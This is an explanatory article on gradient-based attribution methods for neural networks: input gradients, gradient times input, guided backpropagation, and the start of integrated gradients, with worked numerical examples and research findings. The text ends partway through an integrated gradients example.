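# Gradient-based attribution for neural networks: input gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

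## What a gradient attribution measures

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a single prediction of a neural network. Given an input, such as a photograph, and an output, such as the network's score for "rooster", a method returns a number for every input feature (here, every pixel) that is meant to measure how much the feature contributed to the score. These numbers together are the attribution. For an image, people usually draw them as an attribution map, in which the important pixels stand out. The numbers come from derivatives of the network's output, which any software for training networks already computes. The best-known methods are the input gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. The last three date from 2016 and 2017 and the first is older, yet researchers still disagree about what the maps mean. Much of the disagreement comes from a distinction that is visible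 even in a sum of two terms.

### From features to scores

A classifier is a function that takes a list of features x₁, x₂, and so on, and returns one number per class, called the class's score or logit. For an image, the features are the brightness values of the pixels. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for boat become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

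Attribution methods mostly explain a class's score before the softmax, because its probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. The probability of "cat" goes up when the dog score falls, even if the cat score has not changed. Usage varies, however. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the score before the softmax, while *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, defines the method for outputs between 0 and 1.

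The layers lie between the input and the scores. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant called a bias to each sum, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Many image networks use convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image and produces a weighted sum at every position. A 5 by 5 filter on a grey image needs 25 weights, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 100 by 100 image would need 10,000. A layer has many filters, and each produces a grid of activations called a feature map. The map's values are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs, such as an edge in an early layer or perhaps something like a beak in a late one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues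 (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a convolution is still a matrix multiplication once the pixels are suitably rearranged.

### The gradient and the backward pass

The gradient of a score is the list of its partial derivatives, one per feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when that feature moves by a tiny amount and all the others stay put. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one score is enough to show how a computer finds it:

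- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- S = 2h₁ + 5h₂

At the input (1, 2), the forward pass, the ordinary evaluation of the network, gives h₁ = 7, h₂ = ReLU(−1) = 0 and S = 14. The backward pass starts from S and works towards the input. The derivative of S is 2 with respect to h₁ and 5 with respect to h₂. The first ReLU is on, so the 2 passes through unchanged, but the second is off, so the 5 becomes 0. Multiplying the remaining 2 by the connection weights gives 2 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and 2 × 3 = 6 for x₂, so the gradient is (2, 6).

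Backpropagation calculates the gradient by applying the chain rule, starting from the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the same calculation as a sum over all paths from a feature to the score, where each path contributes the product of the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it.

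The backward pass yields the derivatives for the hidden units (the 2 and the 5 above) before it reaches the inputs, so a method that works on feature maps can stop early. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that the whole gradient of one output takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two or three times as much, however many inputs there are. In a timing test with 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as the function itself, while nudging the variables one by one took about 29 times as long. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, so nudging each one would take over 150,000 evaluations. The backward method does need more memory, because the forward pass has to store its intermediate values.

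Training and gradient attribution both use backpropagation. Training differentiates the network's error with respect to the weights, while attribution keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the score with respect to the input or a hidden layer.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient (w₁, w₂) at every input. The importance of x₁ in this model can mean its sensitivity, w₁, which is how strongly y responds when x₁ changes, or its contribution, w₁x₁, which is how much of the current value of y comes from x₁.

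Ancona and colleagues give an example in which ranking inputs by sensitivity and ranking them by contribution produce opposite orders, both correct. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The next dollar should go into the second investment, because it adds $10 to the final capital rather than $1.05. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital is $115,000, of which the first contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000.

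The two quantities do not even share a unit. As *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison for geoscience, notes, a sensitivity comes in units of output per unit of input and a contribution in units of output. It makes sense to ask whether contributions add up to the score. For sensitivities the question is meaningless. (Ancona and colleagues call the two "local" and "global" attribution, which is unlucky, because other authors use "global" for explanations of a model as a whole.)

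With images, it is easier to confuse the score's sensitivity to a pixel with that pixel's contribution to the score. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, say that for a car detector, sensitivity answers "what makes this image more/less a car?", while the more basic question is "what makes this image a car?". Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and raise the score, so sensitivity is high on the flowers, although they are no evidence of a rooster. They use the example to argue for a rival method that divides up the score. The criticism is somewhat unfair, because the gradient is what someone would want if they wished to know which pixels to alter.

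### Why the two come apart in a network

In a linear model, sensitivity and contribution are different numbers, but multiplying the sensitivity to a feature by the feature's value gives its contribution. Ancona and colleagues write that the tasks of finding the two converge only when the model is linear. Since the numbers differ in their own investment example, "converge" can only mean that they are related by this multiplication.

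As long as no ReLU switches on or off, a ReLU network is also a weighted sum plus a constant, and the gradient lists the weights. Montavon and colleagues show that in any ReLU network without biases, the products of each input and its gradient add up to the score. They interpret each product as the presence of a feature times the model's response to it. In the small network above, the products are 2 × 1 and 6 × 2, which add up to 14, the full value of S.

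Most networks have biases, and in those networks the gradient times the input can fail completely as an attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues give the simple example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient times the input is also 0, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, where a feature matters to the output but small changes in it have no effect.

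Interactions between features create a different problem, because the function alone does not determine how much of the output each feature contributed. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (2, 3), the output is 6. The gradient is (3, 2), and multiplying each component by its feature gives 6 and 6, which sum to twice the output. Setting either feature to zero removes the entire 6. Splitting the output between the features therefore requires a rule, and different attribution methods amount to different rules.

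A contribution also needs something to compare with. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* uses the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The sensitivities are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The paper gives the contributions as 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, because sin 0 = 0 and cos 0 = 1. This works only because the function is a sum of separate terms, any of which can be removed. A network can rarely be separated this way, so measuring a contribution requires changing the input, and the result depends on which input is used for comparison. In the example, x₂ contributes 2 compared with x₂ = π, where the cosine is −1, and nothing compared with x₂ = 0.

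This other input, called the baseline, represents the absence of the features. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by arguing that when people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text.

The linear model's contribution w₁x₁ has an implicit baseline of zero, because it equals w₁(x₁ − 0). Zero is a meaningful baseline for money, but for temperature its meaning depends on the scale. With a weight of 0.1 per degree, a day at 20 °C contributes 2, while the same day at 293 kelvin contributes 29.3. The sensitivity is 0.1 on both scales, and the predictions are identical if the model's bias absorbs the difference.

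### Why neither is a causal claim about the world

Sensitivity and contribution both describe the function that the network computes, but they may not describe the thing it predicts. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, with a target y, a feature x₂ that is unrelated to y, and a second feature x₁ = y − x₂. The best linear model is x₁ + x₂, because adding x₂ to x₁ recovers y. If y = 5 and x₂ = 2, then x₁ = 3. Both sensitivities are 1, and the contributions from a zero baseline are 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, even though x₂ on its own carries no information about y and has no effect on it.

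Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may correct for age, and an attribution method will then assign importance to age. A partial derivative also ignores how features vary together. The derivative with respect to x₂ holds x₁ fixed, but in the process that generated the data, x₁ falls by one whenever x₂ rises by one, so the model's output does not change.

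An attribution that credits x₂ describes the model correctly, since the model does add x₂. The harm comes from taking a high attribution as proof that the feature is informative. *Feature salience* (2026) describes this belief as widespread among developers and users of attribution methods, and recounts a famous case in which the attribution map of a car-or-horse classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark. To establish that the classifier was taking a shortcut, people also had to find that the watermark was associated with one of the classes.

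Genuine associations can mislead too. Samek and colleagues recount how a model of pneumonia risk learned that patients with asthma and heart problems were less likely to die, which was true in the data because doctors supervised them more closely. An attribution that credits asthma with lowering the predicted risk would describe the model correctly, but using it to guide treatment would be dangerous.

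*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence into association, intervention and counterfactual, and places feature attribution at the lowest level, association. This seems too strict for the input gradient. A partial derivative is the exact effect of a vanishingly small intervention on the network's input, and the same paper counts changing a prompt and observing the output as an intervention. The gradient cannot by itself support claims about large changes or about anything outside the network. Claims about the world outside the network also require knowledge of how the features cause one another. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) supplies this knowledge by building a causal graph of the features into the calculation, because existing gradient methods can rank a gene above its transcription factor (the protein that regulates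 it).

### What the four methods compute

The input gradient is the derivative of a class score with respect to each feature, evaluated at the input. Integrated gradients averages these derivatives along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its input and baseline values. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by the map's average gradient and adds them into one coarse map of the regions that favour the class.

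The input gradient and SmoothGrad therefore measure sensitivity, and integrated gradients measures contribution. Grad-CAM is harder to classify because it multiplies gradients by activations, much as w₁x₁ multiplies a weight by a feature, but it uses no baseline and its values do not generally sum to the score.

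## The input gradient and guided backpropagation

The input gradient is the oldest of the four methods and requires the least computation, since a single backward pass produces it. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed it for classifiers in general in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, before deep networks became dominant in image recognition. Their "explanation vector" is the gradient of a class's probability with respect to the input.

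Their largest test used 6,512 chemical compounds, some of which cause mutations in DNA. They described each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained a model on 2,000 compounds and computed gradients for the other 4,512. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures cause mutations and that five others counteract some of those ten. When Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 by average gradient, nine of the ten harmful ones came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five protective ones came near the bottom, with a mean rank of 138.

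The gradients also reflected an exception. An epoxide group usually makes a compound mutagenic, but it does not have this effect in steroids, and the epoxide gradients for steroids were just below zero. A single ranking for the whole dataset would have hidden this. The gradient is also unusually well suited to drug design, because a chemist who wants to alter a compound needs to know how sensitive the prediction is to each feature.

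Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the method to deep image classifiers, using a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They justify it by starting from a linear model, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. Near a given image I₀, a deep network's score is approximately linear, w·I + b, where w is the gradient at I₀, so they treat the entries of w as the weights. Pixels with large entries need the least change to affect the score the most, and they write that "one can expect" these pixels to lie on the object.

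Simonyan and colleagues tested this expectation by using the maps to find objects. A segmentation algorithm took the pixels with the largest gradients as examples of the object and grew a region from them, and the box around that region was the predicted location. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this method had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked locations. Their network was trained only on class labels, so its gradients do contain information about where objects are. But finding the object is different from finding what the network relied on. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, its map ought to highlight the water.

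### From derivative to picture

For a colour photograph, the gradient has three signed numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, while a grey-scale map needs one brightness. Converting the three numbers to one involves several choices, which can change the picture a good deal.

One has to choose which output to differentiate. Baehrens and colleagues used the probability, while Simonyan and colleagues preferred the score because it does not depend on the other classes. The algebra below shows the consequences of this choice.

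The sign of the gradient can depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a white ball on a dark background would have positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones. They got clearer maps of ordinary photographs by taking absolute values. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, they advise keeping the sign, because a positive gradient there does indicate support for the class. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) likewise found that gradient methods consistently depend on absolute values for good results. However, a map of absolute values no longer shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score.

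How the colour channels are merged can change the ranking of the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of the three channels, whereas *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) describes adding the absolute values as the usual practice. If one pixel has the gradient (0.6, 0, 0) and another has (0.4, −0.4, 0.4), the first ranks higher by the maximum (0.6 against 0.4) but lower by the sum (0.6 against 1.2).

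Finally, a few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest. If the largest gradient is 100 times the typical one and is displayed at full brightness, the typical pixel appears at 1% brightness and the map looks black. Smilkov and colleagues cap all values at the 99th percentile, which affects about 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 map. The capped maps still look grainy, and SmoothGrad is an attempt to remove the grain.

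### Gradient times input

Gradient times input multiplies each feature by its derivative, giving xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. The best argument for the method is that in a linear model this product is exactly the feature's contribution from a baseline of zero. The maps also look sharper than those of the plain gradient, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) make much the same point in the tutorial *Robust Explainability*, where they describe the multiplication as a filter that is independent of the model.

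Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives any pixel with a value of 0 an attribution of 0, whatever its gradient. If black is coded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that compute the same thing, one for digits coded from 0 to 1 and the other for the same digits coded from −1 to 0. The networks had identical gradients, but multiplying by the input gave different attributions. For example, a black pixel with a derivative of 2 gets 0 under the first coding and −2 under the second.

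Both the gradient and its product with the input fail under saturation, as in the earlier example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The failure begins as soon as x passes 1 and the ReLU outputs 0. At x = 0.9, the gradient is 1 and the product is 0.9, which equals f. At x = 1.1, the gradient and the product are both 0, although f is 1.

Baehrens and colleagues had already encountered a milder form of the zero-gradient problem. In their example, three clusters of points lie in a horizontal row, and the middle one belongs to a different class. The probability of that class peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero even though the horizontal position determines the class. They propose using the matrix of second derivatives, which shows the direction in which the probability curves most steeply. This works at a peak, but on a plateau such as x = 2 every higher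 derivative is also zero, and they concede that their remedy gives no meaningful explanation in flat regions.

Multiplying each feature by its derivative can also give attributions that add up to too much, as with f = x₁x₂, where they added up to twice the output. This follows from a theorem of Euler's about scaling. If multiplying every feature by t multiplies f by tᵏ, the products of features and derivatives add up to k times f. For x₁x₂, k is 2, and for a product of three features it is 3. A ReLU network without biases has k = 1, so its products add up to the score exactly, as Montavon and colleagues found.

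### Scores, probabilities and the softmax

Write p_c for the probability of class c and S_c for its score. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log p_c = S_c − log Σₖ exp(Sₖ).

Differentiating with respect to the input, with ∇ for the gradient, gives

∇ log p_c = ∇S_c − Σₖ pₖ ∇Sₖ,

and since the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative divided by the value,

∇p_c = p_c (∇S_c − Σₖ pₖ ∇Sₖ).

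The sum is an average of all the classes' score gradients, weighted by their probabilities. So the gradient of a probability measures how much more a change in a pixel raises this class's score than it raises the classes' scores on average.

The gradients of a class's score and its probability can rank pixels differently. In the earlier example, the probabilities of cat, dog and boat were 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Suppose that brightening pixel A raises all three scores at a rate of 2, while brightening pixel B raises the cat score at a rate of 1, lowers the dog score at a rate of 3 and leaves the boat score unchanged. The gradient of the cat score is then 2 for A and 1 for B, but the gradient of the cat probability is 0 for A and about 0.42 for B.

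Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, used this difference to object to the score gradient. Adding any function g of the input to every score multiplies each exponential in the softmax by exp(g), which cancels between numerator and denominator. The new network gives the same probabilities as the old one for every image, so it has the same predictions and training error. But the gradient of each score becomes ∇S_c + ∇g, which is arbitrary because g is arbitrary.

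As an extreme example, if g is minus the cat score, the new cat score is 0 for every image. Its attribution map is then blank, even though the network recognises cats as well as before.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) made such an alteration to VGG19, a standard image network. At the last convolutional layer, heatmaps computed from the altered scores always highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, regardless of the class, while those computed from the probabilities did not change. This alteration was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with the same probabilities and very different score gradients.

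The map of a single score therefore doesn't explain a classification, because part of it may show pixels that raise every class's score equally and so don't affect the choice between cat and dog. The gradient of the log-probability avoids this problem, because the probabilities sum to 1 and ∇g cancels. The gradient of the difference between two scores also avoids it.

Srinivas and Fleuret go further and advise practitioners to avoid score gradients altogether, which is probably too strong. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions*, gradient methods located the relevant region better when they explained scores rather than probabilities, although their overall results fluctuated between the two outputs. Probability gradients also shrink as the model becomes more confident. With two classes, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the difference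 of the score gradients, and p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Rescaling the map corrects for this, but Srinivas and Fleuret point out that any noise can then drown out the remaining signal. They also show that adding a ripple such as 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to the training loss would change the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 10, a problem that no choice of output prevents.

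### When gradients track useful features

The shift argument proves that score gradients can be arbitrary. In ordinary trained networks they are not, since Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects well enough to enter a competition. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation based on reading exp(S_c), up to a constant, as the probability of the image among images of class c. The score gradient then points in the direction that makes the image more typical of the class, and it will look sensible if the network happens to have learned roughly what images of the class look like.

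To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained normally. The second had an added training term that pushes this hidden image model towards the real data, the third had a term that pushes it away, and the fourth had a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean colour and measured the accuracy, which should change little if those pixels were unimportant. The versions with the improved image model and with the gradient penalty did best, and the one with the damaged image model did worst.

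A follow-up experiment used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to delete for the ordinary network. The gradients of the two better-behaved networks identified its unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a gradient map shows the reasoning of the particular network it came from, but it fits the idea that the map mostly shows what objects look like.

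It is less clear whether the hidden image model is the cause. The network with the plain gradient penalty was not trained to model the distribution of images, yet an independent classifier recognised pictures generated from it more often (80%) than pictures from the network that was (73%). The term that improves the image model also penalises large gradients, so the cause may instead be that smoother functions have better gradients. These experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

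*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) directly tests the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more. It ranks the pixels of every image by gradient size and makes two versions of the dataset, one that keeps only the top 10%, say, and one that keeps only the bottom 10%, with all other pixels set to zero. It then trains a new network on each version. If larger gradients mark more useful pixels, the network trained on the top pixels should be more accurate. The DiffROAR score is that network's accuracy minus the other's, and a random ranking scores zero on average.

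For a small fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive. On pictures of clothing, a similar network's gradients did no better than a random ranking. For residual networks, a standard deep architecture, on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels, which means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. For networks given adversarial training, where the training images include small changes designed to cause mistakes, the difference was positive throughout and grew with the size of the changes.

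DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may not be what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, where it is known which part of each image determines the class. Each image stacks two squares in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines, which carries no information. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy on this dataset, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. The gradients of ordinary networks still highlighted both the pattern and the digit, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

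The proposed cause is "feature leakage", in which the gradient highlights a location because the digit appears there in other images. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit on top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved a version of this for a network with one very wide hidden layer, using simplified data in which the signal is in one of the blocks in the first half of the input and the second half is noise. They showed that some classifier of the kind that training converges to has a gradient that is equally large on every block in the first half and zero on the rest, wherever the signal is. The theorem guarantees only that such a classifier exists, but a real network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

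A linear example helps explain the result. Suppose an input has ten numbers, all zero except for a +1 or −1 somewhere in the first five, and the sign is the class. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is always 1 in all five places. This gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since changing any of the five numbers would change the score, but it doesn't show which number contributed to the score. Multiplying the gradient by the input would identify that number here, but it would not reliably remove the useless square in BlockMNIST, because that square has ink in it.

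Shah and colleagues leave open why adversarial training makes gradients more informative. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that it works much like their own training terms, since both restrain the gradient. Either way, the gradients explain the adversarially trained network, not the ordinary one that a user may already have.

### Three ways back through a ReLU

Others tried to get cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to show what kind of input activates a given feature map. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) breaks the method into three operations, repeated at each layer on the way back to the input. The DeconvNet returns values to the positions that held the maximum in max-pooling (a forward-pass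 step that keeps only the largest activation in each small window), sets negative values to zero, and applies the layer's filters in reverse. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same as ordinary backpropagation except in how it treats the ReLU. In 2014, Springenberg and colleagues combined the DeconvNet's treatment of the ReLU with that of ordinary backpropagation and called the result guided backpropagation.

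Let y be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, and let R be the signal it receives from the layer above in the backward pass.

- The plain gradient passes R on if y is positive.
- The DeconvNet passes R on if R is positive.
- Guided backpropagation passes R on only if both are positive.

In all other cases the rule sends back zero. Four units cover every combination of signs:

| Unit | y | R | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
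|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one pixel feeds these units with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 1. The plain gradient for the pixel is 5 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −1, so brightening it would lower the score. The DeconvNet gives 5 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 13 and guided backpropagation gives 5. Both results have the wrong sign because the methods discard the negative gradient at unit C, which was active and lowered the class score.

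*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) presents discarding negative signals as a way to find pixels with a beneficial effect on the unit of interest. Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced the sharpest pictures of the methods they compared, but was prone to fail on images with a uniform background. It also seemed the worst at distinguishing two objects in the same image.

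### Why the sharper maps lose the class

Nie, Zhang and Patel proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image when the network has random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the resulting image cannot be an explanation, even if it clearly shows a cat.

The proof concerns a network with one convolutional layer of many filters, followed by a ReLU and a layer of class scores. A two-pixel patch illustrates it. Let the patch be (1, 0) and the filters be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with 200 copies of each. Only the copies of (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively to the patch, so only they fire. Suppose the weight from each copy to the cat score is +1 or −1, chosen at random with equal probability. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights,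 which leaves about 100 copies of each firing filter. These add up to about (200, 0), which is the patch made brighter. The weights for the dog score are chosen independently, but about half of them are also positive, so the sum is again about (200, 0).

The plain gradient keeps the negative weights, which nearly cancel the positive ones and leave a small random remainder that differs from class to class. It therefore produces noise on a network with random weights, which is the correct result for an untrained network.

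The DeconvNet keeps the positive weights but also includes the filters that did not fire. In the example it would add up about 100 copies of all four filters and get roughly zero, so it too produces noise. Max-pooling changes this because a filter that did not fire outputs 0 and is rarely the maximum in its window. Pooling therefore blocks its signal, as the plain gradient's rule would have done. Nie and colleagues confirmed that a random network's DeconvNet maps changed from noise to a recognisable cat once they added a pooling layer.

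Small filters are also essential, because the averaging needs many filters relative to the number of pixels each one covers. With 27 weights per filter, about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, every unit covers the whole image, and even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

The theorem does not cover trained networks, whose weights are not random, so Nie and colleagues offer an approximation for them. They observed that in the trained network VGG-16, the weights into different units of the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions. They infer that the modified signals from all these units down to the image are nearly the same, so the choice of class hardly affects the result. After training, the early layers filter the image by responding to edges, so smooth background drops out and outlines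 remain. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery.

Their experiments support the approximation. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient's maps differed far more than those of the DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the other two barely changed.

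Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism behind a related family of methods, which use the z⁺ rule. This rule divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. The best known of these methods is a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. Under the z⁺ rule, each layer multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix whose columns all point in the same direction. The method therefore produces the same pattern whatever vector it starts from at the output, and only the pattern's overall strength changes.

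A layer with the matrix rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) shows how fast this happens. If the signals start as (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog, they become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) after one layer. After five such layers they are (0.50016, 0.49984) and (0.49984, 0.50016), and a viewer could not tell the maps apart. Sixt and colleagues found a similarly negligible difference between the maps for a Persian cat and a spaniel in the same image. The plain gradient avoids this because its matrices contain negative entries, which keep the directions apart.

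This theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation, though people sometimes cite it against the method. Guided backpropagation uses the network's own weights, including negative ones, and its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues instead refer to the analysis of Nie and colleagues and add measurements. They fed pairs of random vectors into the top of the network in place of a class and compared the resulting signals further down. For guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet, the signals had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. Both methods also fail when researchers randomize the network's later layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) has since proposed a single theory for both families that does not require non-negative matrices and is based on how the backward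 signal comes to align with the input.

Sixt and colleagues think the defect went unnoticed for years because most images in the standard datasets contain one object, so a map that outlines whatever is in the picture looks like a good explanation of the predicted class. One repair is to multiply the guided map by a map that depends on the class, as Guided Grad-CAM does. The defect may not matter much in some applications. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local detail is enough to predict the disease and the image contains no competing evidence for another class.

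## Integrated gradients: adding up gradients from a baseline to the input

The input gradient fails under saturation because it measures the score's sensitivity only at the input, where the score may already be flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found an example in an image classifier that gave a photograph of a reflex camera a probability of 0.994. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay above the camera or to its left. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so the classification did not require them.

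They also darkened thirty photographs step by step to black. For most of the photographs, the probability rose as brightness increased from black and levelled off by a fifth of full brightness. Most of the change in the output therefore happened in very dark versions of the picture, which an ordinary gradient map leaves out. Integrated gradients, which they first described in this preprint and developed in their 2017 paper, averages the gradients over all the versions from black to full brightness.

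### The formula

Let F be the output to be explained, x the input and x′ the baseline. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the features move together along a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, α = 0.5 gives the photograph at half brightness. The derivative under the integral is the ordinary input gradient, taken at a point on this line instead of at the input. The first factor is the feature's change from baseline to input. The second factor is the network's average sensitivity to that feature along the line, because an integral over an interval of length 1 is an average.

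In a linear model, the derivative is the same everywhere, so the formula reduces to the feature's contribution, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline gets an attribution of 0, whatever its gradients.

### Why the attributions add up

Integrated gradients has the property of completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). To prove it, write g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output at a given point on the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). The chain rule gives

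g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

We then integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). The right side becomes the sum of the attributions.

The proof uses derivatives, and a ReLU has none at zero, so Sundararajan and colleagues require F to be differentiable almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of inputs that has no volume. This is not quite enough, because the path from baseline to input is a line, which has no volume either, and F may lack derivatives all along it. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives where its two inputs are equal, which is true at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022), which also corrects a claim that the method is unique, places the condition on the path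 itself. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom, 2023) later showed that the attributions for networks with ReLU and max functions coincide with those for smooth approximations of the same networks. In the example above, a smooth version of the maximum gives each feature an attribution of 0.5.

### Two examples by hand

In the earlier saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient was 0. The line from a baseline of 0 to the input is x = 2α. The derivative is 1 until x reaches 1, at α = 0.5, and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

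For f = x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the line is (α, 3α).

- The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂ = 3α, which averages 1.5. Multiplied by the distance of 1, it gives 1.5.
- The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁ = α, which averages 0.5. Multiplied by the distance of 3, it also gives 1.5.

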